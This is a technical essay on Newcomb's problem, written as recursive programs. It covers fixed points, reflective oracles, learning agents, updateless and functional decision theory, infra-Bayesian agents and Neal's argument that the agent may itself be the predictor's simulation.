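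The same function appears in a coordination game that Zhang and Amin take from later work by Stuhlmüller and Goodman. Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés but can't communicate. Before thinking about the other, Alice would go to café A with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.45. Each then imagines the other's reasoning and conditions on both choosing the same café. A full round multiplies the odds of café A by 4 × 0.45/0.55, or about 3.3, so at depth 8 Alice goes there with probability 0.9999. Both going to café B would be just as consistent, but iteration moves the probabilities away from that outcome.

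Some choice rules have no solution among definite choices but have one among probabilities. Marion, for example, takes both boxes when she predicts a full box and one box when she predicts an empty one. If she one-boxes with probability p, and her simulation of the predictor is a separate draw, the simulated box is empty with probability 1 − p. She takes one box only when it is empty, so p = 1 − p, and p is 0.5.

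A fixed point exists whenever F is continuous and defined for every p from 0 to 1. F(0) can't be below 0 and F(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of F starts on or above the diagonal line where F(p) = p and ends on or below it. Because F is continuous, its graph must meet the line somewhere.

A fixed point may not exist. Suppose the agent keeps only runs that pay at least $1,001,000, and draws its action and the prediction separately. That payoff requires both a full box and the visible $1,000, so the only runs that survive are those in which the agent two-boxes and the predictor forecast one-boxing. Such runs exist for any p above 0, so F(p) is 0 there. None exist when p is 0, so F(0) is undefined and no probability satisfies F(p) = p. With a fair coin as the base case, the agent at depth 1 always takes both boxes, and at depth 2 guess-and-check searches forever for a run that meets the condition.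 In Zhang and Amin's semantics, that inference raises an exception, which they distinguish from running forever.

A small error in the predictor restores a solution. If the predictor reverses its forecast 1% of the time, the box is sometimes full even for an agent that never one-boxes. F(0) is then 0, so p = 0 is a solution, and it is the only one. The agent always takes both boxes and achieves its goal 1% of the time.

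### An agent that wants to be unpredictable

The last function has exactly one solution, but iteration may not find it. Suppose an agent gets one unit whenever its action differs from the prediction, and nothing otherwise. One-boxing then has expected utility 1 − p and two-boxing has p. An agent that weights actions by expected utility one-boxes with probability

```
F(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−alpha × (1 − 2p)))
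```

As p increases, F(p) decreases, so the two can be equal only once, at 0.5. Near that point, each step of iteration reverses the distance from 0.5 and multiplies it by alpha/2. If alpha is below 2 the distance shrinks, but if alpha is above 2 it grows. Here are the probabilities of one-boxing when the agent at depth 0 one-boxes 60% of the time:

| Depth | Alpha = 1 | Alpha = 4 |
|---|---|---|
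| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With alpha at 4, the values end up alternating between 0.979 and 0.021. A programmer who picked an even depth would report that the agent nearly always takes one box, and one who picked an odd depth would report the opposite. Both answers are far from the solution, which is 0.5. Using a fair coin as the base case hides the problem, because the values start at 0.5 and F leaves them there.

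The oscillation comes from the method of solving the equation, and small changes remove it. If each new guess is the average of the old guess and F(p), the values converge to 0.5 when alpha is 4. Weighting each run by its own payoff also removes the oscillation, because F is then a straight line whose slope lies between −1 and 0 for any positive alpha. Plain iteration then always converges, though slowly when alpha is large.

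As alpha grows without limit, F approaches a step function. An agent that never makes mistakes one-boxes for certain when p is below 0.5 and two-boxes for certain when p is above it, so F jumps over the diagonal, the line where F(p) = p. When p is exactly 0.5, both actions are equally good, and the agent may mix them in any proportion, including half and half. Allowing any such mixture fills the gap and restores the fixed point.

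### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same idea to let programs predict each other without simulation. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. The predictor needs this because the agent it forecasts also consults the oracle, so an oracle for ordinary programs would not be enough. A second oracle could answer questions about programs that use the first, and a third about programs that use the second, but each would cover only the levels below it, like a depth limit.

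A program queries the oracle about whether some other program returns 1 with probability greater than a threshold t. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above t and no if it is below t. If the probability equals t, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random. It answers repeated queries independently.

The oracle needs random answers because some programs do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would never return 1. If it always answered no, it would also be wrong, because the program would always return 1. But if it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold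 where a random answer is allowed.

To prove that such an oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate by an infinite list of probabilities, which gives the chance of a yes for every question and the chance of returning 1 for every program. They then define which lists may follow from a given one. Each program's probability must agree with the next step of its computation, and each answer must be yes above the threshold and no below it. At the threshold, any probability of yes is allowed. A reflective oracle corresponds to a list that may follow from itself, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem covers rules that allow several outcomes, if the allowed outcomes form a set without gaps and don't disappear in the limit. Both conditions hold because the rule leaves the answer free at the threshold.

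An agent with two actions can now choose by asking a single question. Its designers scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and write a program that models the environment with the agent's own output set to each action in turn. This program returns 1 with probability

```
(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2
```

using expected utilities. The agent asks whether that probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The environment may contain a predictor that calls the agent, but this causes no regress, since the agent does nothing except consult the oracle and always halts.

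Fallenstein and colleagues call this agent a causal decision theorist, and it acts like one in Newcomb's problem. Suppose action 1 is two-boxing and the payoffs are divided by 1001. Two-boxing is better by 1/1001 whatever the oracle leads the predictor to forecast, so the program returns 1 with probability 0.5005. Because this is above one half, the oracle must return yes, and the agent takes both boxes. For the agent that wants to mismatch its predictor, the same program returns 1 with probability p. If p were above one half, the agent would always two-box, making p zero. If p were below one half, it would always one-box, making p one. The only consistent value of p is therefore 0.5, which the agent reaches without softmax noise.

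When several of these agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Conversely, each Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it. A game with several equilibria therefore has several reflective oracles, and the existence proof doesn't select one.

Fallenstein and colleagues also extend the oracle to programs that may never halt. The oracle must still answer yes if a program returns 1 with probability above t, and no if it returns 0 with probability above 1 − t. The endless `choose()` never returns either value, so the oracle may give any answer about it. The least solution gives both actions probability zero, whereas a reflective oracle distributes the missing probability between them, and the conditions don't determine the split.

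Later work brings the oracle closer to something computable but doesn't settle which oracle to use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that converge to the right values but can't compute how close they are. With such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct players who give some probability to every computable strategy and to one another's best strategies, and who approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. They also build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also uses reflective oracles for self-predicting agents, and adds a variant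 called the reflective universal inductor.

### Agents that learn from a predictor

An agent can also reach a fixed point by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study agents that repeat a decision, estimate the reward from each action, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Normally the environment responds only to the agent's actions. In their Newcomblike decision processes, rewards and later situations may also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

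Their version of Newcomb's problem has a visible box worth 5 and an opaque box worth 10 when full. If the policy one-boxes with probability q, the box is full with probability q, whichever action the agent takes. For any q, two-boxing earns 5 more on average than one-boxing. But the policy earns 5 + 5q on average, so always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5. The prediction and the action are independent draws, as in the depth-limited program, but a learner replaces the inference.

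A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with nonzero probability is a best action, given how the environment responds to that policy. Such a policy is a fixed point for an agent that makes no mistakes. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Always taking one box is not ratifiable because, when the predictor expects it, taking both boxes would pay more.

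Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner meets two conditions, any policy it settles on is ratifiable. In the long run, the learner must nearly always choose an action that it rates best or close to best, and if its policy settles down, its estimates must become accurate for that policy. If some action were better under the final policy than one the learner was still taking, the learner would eventually rate that action higher and move away from the policy.

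To estimate the reward of every action accurately, the learner must keep trying them all. Without enough exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only a weaker property, that the actions the policy takes all yield equal reward. A policy that always takes the same action satisfies this trivially, so a learner that stopped trying two-boxing early could keep one-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that in many versions of the story, the predictor predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy. This is an ordinary learning problem, and a learner that tries both actions would find that one-boxing pays more.

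Every Newcomblike decision process with continuous rewards and transitions has a ratifiable policy, again by Kakutani's theorem, but learners don't always reach one. In Death in Damascus, where the traveller dies if Death correctly predicts which city he chooses, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city with probability 1/2. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for rare experiments never picks the cities with equal probability, so it can't converge to any policy.

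A softmax learner can converge to a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues tested one on an uneven version in which meeting Death in Aleppo gave a reward of 5 and surviving gave 10. The ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two times in three, which in this case also has the highest average reward. They raised alpha over time at various speeds and ran at least 20,000 trials for each speed. A trial counted as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds (a learner that always went there would value it at 5). The learner converged reliably if alpha rose slowly enough.

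In other problems the learner appears never to converge. One is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In the five runs that Bell and colleagues show for a learner that rarely experiments, the favourite action kept changing, at longer and longer intervals. They conjecture that softmax learners don't converge in this game either. They prove that softmax learners don't converge in a specially built problem with three actions. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a softmax learner close to that policy tends to move further away.

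A similar problem arises in performative reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment it then faces. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment it produces. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers environments that may react abruptly, where there may be no stable deterministic policy. The learner can instead draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode, and the paper distinguishes two kinds of stability for this setting. Both weight the gain from a different action in each situation by how often that situation arises, but local stability uses its frequency under the current policies, while global stability uses its frequency under the alternative policy.

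Mandal gives a learning method that achieves local stability no matter how the environment reacts. He also constructs a case where local stability is possible but every mixture remains a fixed distance from global stability. The two kinds of stability can't differ in Newcomb's problem, because it has only one situation and every policy reaches it.

### Which solution should the program return?

When the equation has several solutions, stability under iteration is an obvious way to choose among them. It has a clear meaning for a learner, which actually moves from one policy to the next. For a single decision, iteration is only a method of calculation, and other methods can reach different solutions for the same agent and predictor. For example, under the agreement condition with alpha at 0.001 and a starting point of p = 0.1, plain iteration goes to 1. Newton's method, which Stuhlmüller and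 Goodman also use, jumps to about −0.03 and then converges to 0.

A game can also have more than one stable policy. In Bell and colleagues' coordination game, two players who follow the same policy get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. With a high alpha, iteration leads to one of the first two, depending on where it starts.

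The base case can break the tie, but it may choose the worse solution. Suppose one-boxing pays 2 if the predictor foresaw it and 0 otherwise, while two-boxing pays 1.5 either way. Always one-boxing and always two-boxing are both consistent. If depth 0 is a fair coin, one-boxing pays an average of 1 at depth 1, so an agent with a high alpha takes the sure 1.5 there and at every later depth. If the agent at depth 0 one-boxes 80% of the time, one-boxing pays an average of 1.6 at depth 1 and the agent ends up with 2. The base case is therefore a substantive assumption, missing from Newcomb's story, about what the predictor expects of an agent it hasn't analyzed. With the agreement condition, the base case hardly matters as long as the agent at depth 0 has some chance of one-boxing.

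Picking the solution with the highest payoff would give 2 in this example and one-boxing under the agreement condition. The usual difficulty is that the agent and the predictor both have to apply this rule. If the agent selects p = 1 while the predictor selects p = 0, the agent takes one box and finds it empty. But if the predictor runs the agent's own code, and that code includes the rule for choosing a solution, both select the same solution. Highest payoff is therefore the best supported of the three rules for `choose()`, though this argument wouldn't apply to a predictor that used different code.

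It still can't produce one-boxing with independent draws, where two-boxing is the only solution. A fixed point may even be the worst available policy. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes a Newcomb-like problem in which an agent that takes the first of two actions with probability p earns 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4 on average. Always taking the first action earns 3/4. An agent that minimizes regret, comparing each choice with what the other action would have earned at the time, ends up at p = 0 and earns 1/4, the lowest possible reward.

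Several recent papers therefore drop the stability requirement and look for the policy that earns the most once the environment has responded to it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods because their repeated retraining leads to stable but suboptimal policies. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) lets parts of the environment follow policies that are functions of the agent's own. If such a function returns the agent's policy unchanged, that part of the environment is in effect a copy of the agent, like the predictor when it runs `choose()`.

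*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that rates policies by their worst-case expected payoff over a set of hypotheses. The paper reports that this agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, though the work is a proof of concept for problems with a single situation. Worst-case reasoning isn't needed for one-boxing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor independently predicts one-boxing with the same probability, the average payoff is 1 + 999 × p, in units of $1,000. An agent that maximizes this over p one-boxes every time, even though p = 1 doesn't solve p = F(p).

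## Replacing every call to the agent by the action under test

In the formula 1 + 999 × p, p is both the agent's chance of one-boxing and the chance that the predictor forecasts it, so raising one raises the other. A programmer can build the same link into `choose()` without any probabilities. The boxes and the predictor go into a separate program, which calls the agent twice:

```
world():
    prediction = choose()
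    million    = 1000 if prediction is one-box, otherwise 0
    action     = choose()
    thousand   = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    return million + thousand
```

The agent has a copy of this code. It tests an action by substitution, which means writing the action in place of both calls and running the edited program:

```
choose():
    for each action a:
        value(a) = result of world() with a in place of every choose()
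    return the action with the highest value
```

With one-boxing in both places, `world()` returns 1000. With two-boxing in both places, it returns 1. The agent therefore takes one box.

Replacing every call to the agent removes the need for a depth limit, because the edited program never calls the agent. The real `world()` calls `choose()` twice, and each call runs two edited copies, so the whole problem takes four short runs. A predictor that ran the agent twice would add two more, but with random stopping it could make the program run forever. Neither call has information about whether it is the prediction or the real choice. The forecast is always right because `choose()` no longer makes random choices, so both calls do the same calculation and return the same action.

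The payoffs are the same as in the earlier program, where the programmer had to set the action and the prediction to the same candidate action by hand. Here the code of `world()` makes them match, so the same `choose()` also works on other problems.

The programmer still has to decide what the agent may substitute. The agent that earns one unit by mismatching its predictor earns nothing if it substitutes either definite action for both calls. If it may also substitute a coin that lands on one-boxing with probability p, and each call tosses the coin separately, the action and the prediction differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A fair coin is best and earns half a unit on average. If both calls use the same random bits, the action and the prediction always match, so the agent earns nothing with any coin.

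### From updateless to functional decision theory

The idea developed on the forum LessWrong. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) describes an agent that knows its own source code, S, and has an input, X, containing all its memories and observations. To evaluate an output, the agent works out what would follow if S returned that output on X. Most immediately, every program that calls S with input X would receive that output. The agent looks for such calls in the programs that might describe its world, and picks the output whose consequences it prefers.

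The consequences of an output can be hard to work out, so Dai gives the agent a "mathematical intuition" subroutine. For each possible output, the subroutine assigns probabilities to the ways the world programs might run, and the agent chooses the output with the highest expected utility. The proposal leaves open how the subroutine works. The theory became known as updateless decision theory because the agent doesn't revise the probabilities of the world programs when it receives X.

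Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a world program that calls the agent, and replaced the intuitive idea of “could” with proofs. The agent searches, up to a maximum length, for proofs of statements such as "if the agent returns one-boxing, the world returns 1000", then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. A commenter asked what this added to substitution, the simpler method of replacing every call to the agent with a constant and keeping the constant that gives the highest payoff. The reply was "not much", except that a proof search would also detect a different function that provably returned the same value as the agent.

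*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) is mainly about that exception. If a programmer replaces both calls in `world()` with the agent's code, `world()` becomes a constant program, which takes no input and returns a value determined by its code alone. The agent can still control that value, since part of the code is the agent's own reasoning. But nothing in the program marks where the agent's choice comes in. Nesov argues that the problem statement shouldn't mark it either, and that the agent should work out from the code what depends on its decision.

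*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts the idea in a form that philosophers could compare with causal and evidential decision theory. Its agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. In the agent's graph of the world, one node stands for that output, and arrows run from it to everything that depends on it. The agent sets the node to each action in turn and follows the arrows to compute the expected utility. A causal decision theorist does the same with a node for the physical act, which has no arrow to the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the functional agent computes an expected utility of 990 for one-boxing and 11 for two-boxing. The substitution program gives the same averages if `world()` reverses the forecast 1% of the time.

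These are also the evidential averages, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. There is no arrow from the decision function to the cancer, because a lesion doesn't compute what the agent will decide. The functional agent therefore smokes, and it also one-boxes. In a program, the line that decides who has the lesion would contain no call to `choose()`. (Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless recommend dropping the smoking lesion from the debate. If everyone followed evidential decision theory, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that worries the evidential agent wouldn't exist.)

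### A box the agent can see into

Substitution and conditioning come apart when the agent sees what is in the box before it chooses. `choose()` then takes what the agent sees as its argument. In a common version, the predictor fills the box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing a full box:

```
world():
    prediction = choose(full)
    box        = full if prediction is one-box, otherwise empty
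    million    = 1000 if box is full, otherwise 0
    action     = choose(box)
    thousand   = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    return million + thousand
```

Suppose the agent sees a full box and replaces only the calls to `choose(full)`. One-boxing gives 1000. But when it tests two-boxing, the edited program leaves the box empty and calls `choose(empty)`, which the agent hasn't replaced. That call tests its own actions by running `world()`, which begins by calling `choose(full)`, so the program again recurses forever.

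Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this by giving their agent a probability q that it would two-box on seeing an empty box. With a 99% predictor, one-boxing on a full box is worth 990 + 0.01 × q and two-boxing is worth 10.01 + 0.99 × q, so q makes no difference to the decision. The agent can also avoid guessing by substituting a whole policy, a rule that gives an action for each thing it might see. Nesov describes this in a comment as a single unconditional choice of a conditional action. There are four policies:

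| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Payoff, perfect predictor | Average payoff, 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | 1000 | 990 |
| one-box | two-box | 1000 | 990.01 |
| two-box | one-box | 0 | 10.01 |
| two-box | two-box | 1 | 11 |

With the 99% predictor, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing a full box and to take both boxes after seeing an empty one.

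An agent that sees a full box and conditions on it discards every run in which the box is empty. In the remaining runs, one-boxing always pays 1000 and two-boxing always pays 1001, so the agent takes both boxes. This comparison requires a slightly fallible predictor, because a perfect one would leave no runs in which the agent two-boxes in front of a full box, as the agreement condition did. The agent also takes both boxes when it sees an empty one, so it follows the policy in the last row and averages 11.

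If an agent that uses substitution replaced the calls and then conditioned on seeing a full box, it would also compare 1001 with 1000. An evidential agent that compared policies before looking would one-box, as Di Lavore and Román found. The choice depends on whether the agent discards the runs with an empty box before or after it compares its options.

Dai's own example has the same structure. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In the program, the agent starts with $100. With an accurate predictor, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing always leaves it with $100. Once the agent has conditioned on heads, paying costs it $100 and gains it nothing.

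Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing when the agent can see that the box is full by pointing out that causal and evidential agents would both commit themselves to it in advance if they could. An evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold, because it does worse if it sees the contents. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that it isn't obvious which agent does better. Among agents who see a million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same holds among agents who see an empty box. The functional agent does better only if we also count how often each agent gets to see the million. Both comparisons are correct. In `world()`, the predictor calls `choose(full)` first, so the agent has to answer before there is any box to look at. That favours counting all the runs when we judge the program, but a person who sees a full box can still ask why the other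 runs matter now.

### Which calls are calls to the agent?

To substitute an action, the agent has to know which calls to replace. In `world()` it can search for its own name. Nesov's second version of the problem gives the predictor a function of its own, here called `forecast()`:

```
world2():
    prediction = forecast()
    million    = 1000 if prediction is one-box, otherwise 0
    action     = choose()
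    thousand   = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    return million + thousand
```

`forecast()` always returns the same action as `choose()`, but its code may look completely different. An agent that searches the program for its own name therefore finds only the call that chooses the boxes and misses `forecast()`. As in the causal calculation, it tests both actions against the same forecast, finds that two-boxing pays 1 more, and takes both boxes. `forecast()` also returns two-boxing, so the agent gets 1.

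The program may not finish if `forecast()` is a copy of the agent's procedure under another name, because `forecast()` then tests actions by running `world2()`, which calls `forecast()` again.

An agent that searches for proofs can do better if there is a short enough proof that `forecast()` and `choose()` return the same action. In *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a separate module of the agent, the Correlator, looks for proofs that two pieces of code have the same output. Another module, the Simulator, runs code for a limited number of steps. The Correlator can't identify every pair that has the same output, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they return the same result.

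Sometimes the program contains no call to replace. Suppose the predictor ran the agent yesterday and wrote down the result, so the prediction line now reads `prediction = one-box`. To connect this line with its own choice, the agent would have to prove that `choose()` returns one-boxing, which it can't do before it has chosen. If it treats the line as a constant, it takes both boxes, and a good predictor would have written down two-boxing instead. The agent needs to know how the prediction was made, which the line doesn't show.

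A predictor might also use a summary, such as the share of similar people who took one box. That figure depends on the agent's decision function only to the extent that those people reasoned as the agent does. Dai allows for partial links, such as a function that agrees with the agent on only some inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that mental models and notes on paper can create this dependence as well as simulations, and that an imperfect model weakens it without removing it. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators of different designs doing the same sum. But they don't explain how to find these links. Their agent receives the graph as an input, and they call finding its structure perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

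Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the forecast is a call to the agent with probability w, and otherwise comes from a statistic unrelated to the agent. Substitution then favours one-boxing by 1000 × w − 1, so the agent should take one box whenever w is above 0.1%. The agent has to decide whether the forecast ever calls it, but doesn't need an accurate estimate of how often.

Schwarz describes a case where linking the agent's choice to someone else's seems to hurt the agent. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, while a causal decision theorist would decline and live a happier life. In a program,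 the father's decision would be another call to `choose()`, and the son's existence would be like a full box that he can already see. Anyone who one-boxes when the million is visible, on the grounds that the predictor ran the same function, has to explain why the father's call is different.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

Schwarz, who reviewed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal, also objects that its central supposition is undefined. A decision function's output is a mathematical fact. If the function returns one-boxing, supposing that it returned two-boxing is like supposing that a false sum is true. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions only to derive contradictions. They could derive any conclusion from this one, including that the box is empty and that it is full.

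He adds that an agent that supposes this while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has consistent probabilities. It is also unclear what else stays fixed, such as whether a function that gave a different answer in one problem would also give a different answer in another. With the transparent box, the same question arises within a single problem, because a test of `choose(full)` needs some assumption about `choose(empty)`.

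The objection is easy to answer for the programs above, because the edited `world()` is an ordinary program with a constant where a call used to be. Running it doesn't require anyone to suppose that `choose()` returns something it doesn't. The programmer also decides what stays fixed by choosing which calls to edit. But this answer covers only calls that the agent can find. With `forecast()`, the agent has to reason about what another piece of code would return if `choose()` returned something else, so Schwarz's question still applies.

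Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be impossible. The comparison works best for an agent that hasn't finished deliberating, because it doesn't yet know which of its suppositions is impossible.

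Slepnev's proof search relies on this ignorance. "If the agent returns two-boxing, the world returns 1" is true of an agent that one-boxes simply because the "if" part is false. So is "if the agent returns two-boxing, the world returns 5000." The method works only as long as the agent can't prove the second statement. When a commenter asked why it couldn't, Nesov agreed that an agent that proved it wouldn't two-box could then prove any payoff for two-boxing. His fix is to have the agent take an action as soon as it proves that it won't take it. If the proof system is consistent, the agent can then never find such a proof.

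Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Another commenter imagined a world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent's intuition module assigns 99% probability to the statements that action 1 leads to a payoff of 1 and that action 2 leads to a payoff of 5. The agent picks action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, but the first is true only because the agent never picks action 1. So a designer can't test Dai's subroutine by checking only whether the statements it rates as probable are true.

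Schwarz suggests a different supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this action", which is false of some agents but not impossible. In a program, this would mean editing the agent's source file. A predictor that reads the file would then change its forecast, but one with its own rewritten version of the agent would not. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because the agent would still have to imagine every predictor of its actual function forecasting as if that function behaved like the other one.

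### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the impossible supposition by treating a wrong forecast as a contradiction. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, each possible state includes the policy the predictor foresaw. If the agent acts against that policy, the run stops and its probability disappears. The agent rates each policy by its loss under the worst forecast it could face, and the probability that disappeared adds no loss.

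In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, a one-boxer contradicts a forecast of two-boxing, so this forecast can't be its worst case. Only the correct forecast remains, so the agent expects $1 million. By the same reasoning, a two-boxer expects $1,000. The method works like the agreement condition, except that it doesn't rescale the surviving runs.

This replacement fails for the transparent box with a perfect predictor. If the predictor predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing a full box, it leaves the box empty. Even if the agent would in fact have one-boxed, it never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. The agent's worst case is therefore an empty box, whatever it would do with a full one, and it has no reason to prefer one-boxing.

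Noise can fix this if the problem repeats. Suppose the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects two-boxing. The agent then occasionally sees a full box, takes only that one, and contradicts the forecast. If the predictor keeps making the same wrong forecast, only 37% of the original probability remains after 100 rounds. Over enough rounds, the wrong forecast stops being the worst case, and one-boxing on a full box becomes optimal. The post describes the theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, with the advantage that it runs as code.

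Aryal and colleagues ran such code on Newcomb's problem in 2026, with $1 in the visible box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their agent compares a list of policies, each a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor reads the policy and has an accuracy, a, between 0.5 and 1:

```
P(forecasts one-boxing) = p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a)
average payoff          = 11 − 10a + p × (20a − 11)
```

The payoffs are the same as in the version by Di Lavore and colleagues, so the two choices again earn the same on average when the predictor's accuracy, p, is 0.55. The best policy's average payoff falls as p increases to 0.55, then rises. At 0.5, always one-boxing earns $5 on average and always two-boxing earns $6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy and earned the corresponding reward.

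Aryal and colleagues compare the infra-Bayesian agent with causal and evidential agents on this problem by argument only. A causal agent would two-box and miss the $10, they say, while an evidential agent would one-box without modelling the causes correctly. They did test the infra-Bayesian agent against classical Bayesian agents in gambling tasks. In one, the better-paying of two slot machines could also cause a loss of 1,000. A classical agent that wrongly considered this trap unlikely had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When the trap really was rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a classical agent with an accurate prior.

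The Newcomb experiment doesn't test learning, because the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. With no uncertainty about either, the worst-case expected payoff is the same as the ordinary expected payoff. The agent one-boxes because it rates whole policies, whereas the learners that Bell and colleagues studied estimate the value of each action and can settle only on ratifiable policies. The agent also doesn't have to find the predictor's call to its choice function, because its programmers wrote the forecast as a formula containing p.

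## An agent that may be the one inside the predictor

The program calls `choose()` twice, first when the predictor decides whether to put the million in the opaque box and again when the agent takes the boxes. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque one. That is true during the second call, but the result of the first determines what the box contains. An agent that can't tell which call it is in may therefore have an ordinary causal reason to take one box.

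### Neal's argument

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes this argument about human players. Almost any memory might affect what a person decides, so he thinks a predictor this accurate would have to measure her brain in detail and simulate her thinking. On a functionalist view, where consciousness depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulation is a conscious being. A person deciding between the boxes then can't know that she isn't the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal also assumes that the simulated person cares about the real one, or that she already meant to give the money to charity. She should therefore take one box, which may gain the real person $1,000,000 and at worst costs $1,000.

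Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would surely tell the agent to take both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, since the predictor may be simulating the agent without the friend, and that a friend who is there and understands the situation would advise taking one box. The second part of this reply works only if the friend is as unsure as the agent about being in a simulation, because a friend who knew the boxes were real would still say to take both.

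Neal says that Scott Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis reached the idea independently in 2005. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson's name for the first premise is that predicting the choice is "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor must contain a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the person. This is because people could base their choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters.

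### The threshold of 1 in 1,001

A predictor that calls `choose()` already runs the agent's full inference, so the argument is easy to write as a program. Let s be the agent's probability that its present run is the predictor's:

```
choose():
    candidate = one-box or two-box, with probability 1/2 each
    other     = choose()
    if flip(s): prediction = candidate and action = other
    otherwise:  prediction = other and action = candidate
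    million   = 1000 if prediction is one-box, otherwise 0
    thousand  = 1 if action is two-box, otherwise 0
    payoff    = million + thousand
    weight each candidate by exp(alpha × its average payoff)
    return candidate
```

There are four cases:

| This run is | The other call returns | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the real one | one-box | 1000 | 1001 | −1 |
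| the real one | two-box | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| the predictor's | one-box | 1000 | 0 | 1000 |
| the predictor's | two-box | 1001 | 1 | 1000 |

The gain depends on which run this is but not on what the other call returns. Its average is

```
1000 × s − (1 − s) = 1001 × s − 1
```

so a causal agent takes one box whenever s is above 1/1001. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in either run, the gain is 499.5. The dominance argument no longer applies, because two-boxing is better in the real run and one-boxing is better in the predictor's.

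In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal derives the same 499.5 and compares it with the evential gain, which is 999 × R for a predictor with accuracy R. The causal gain doesn't depend on R because it includes only the effects of the present run. The evidential gain also includes what the other run probably does, so it is about twice as large for a nearly perfect predictor.

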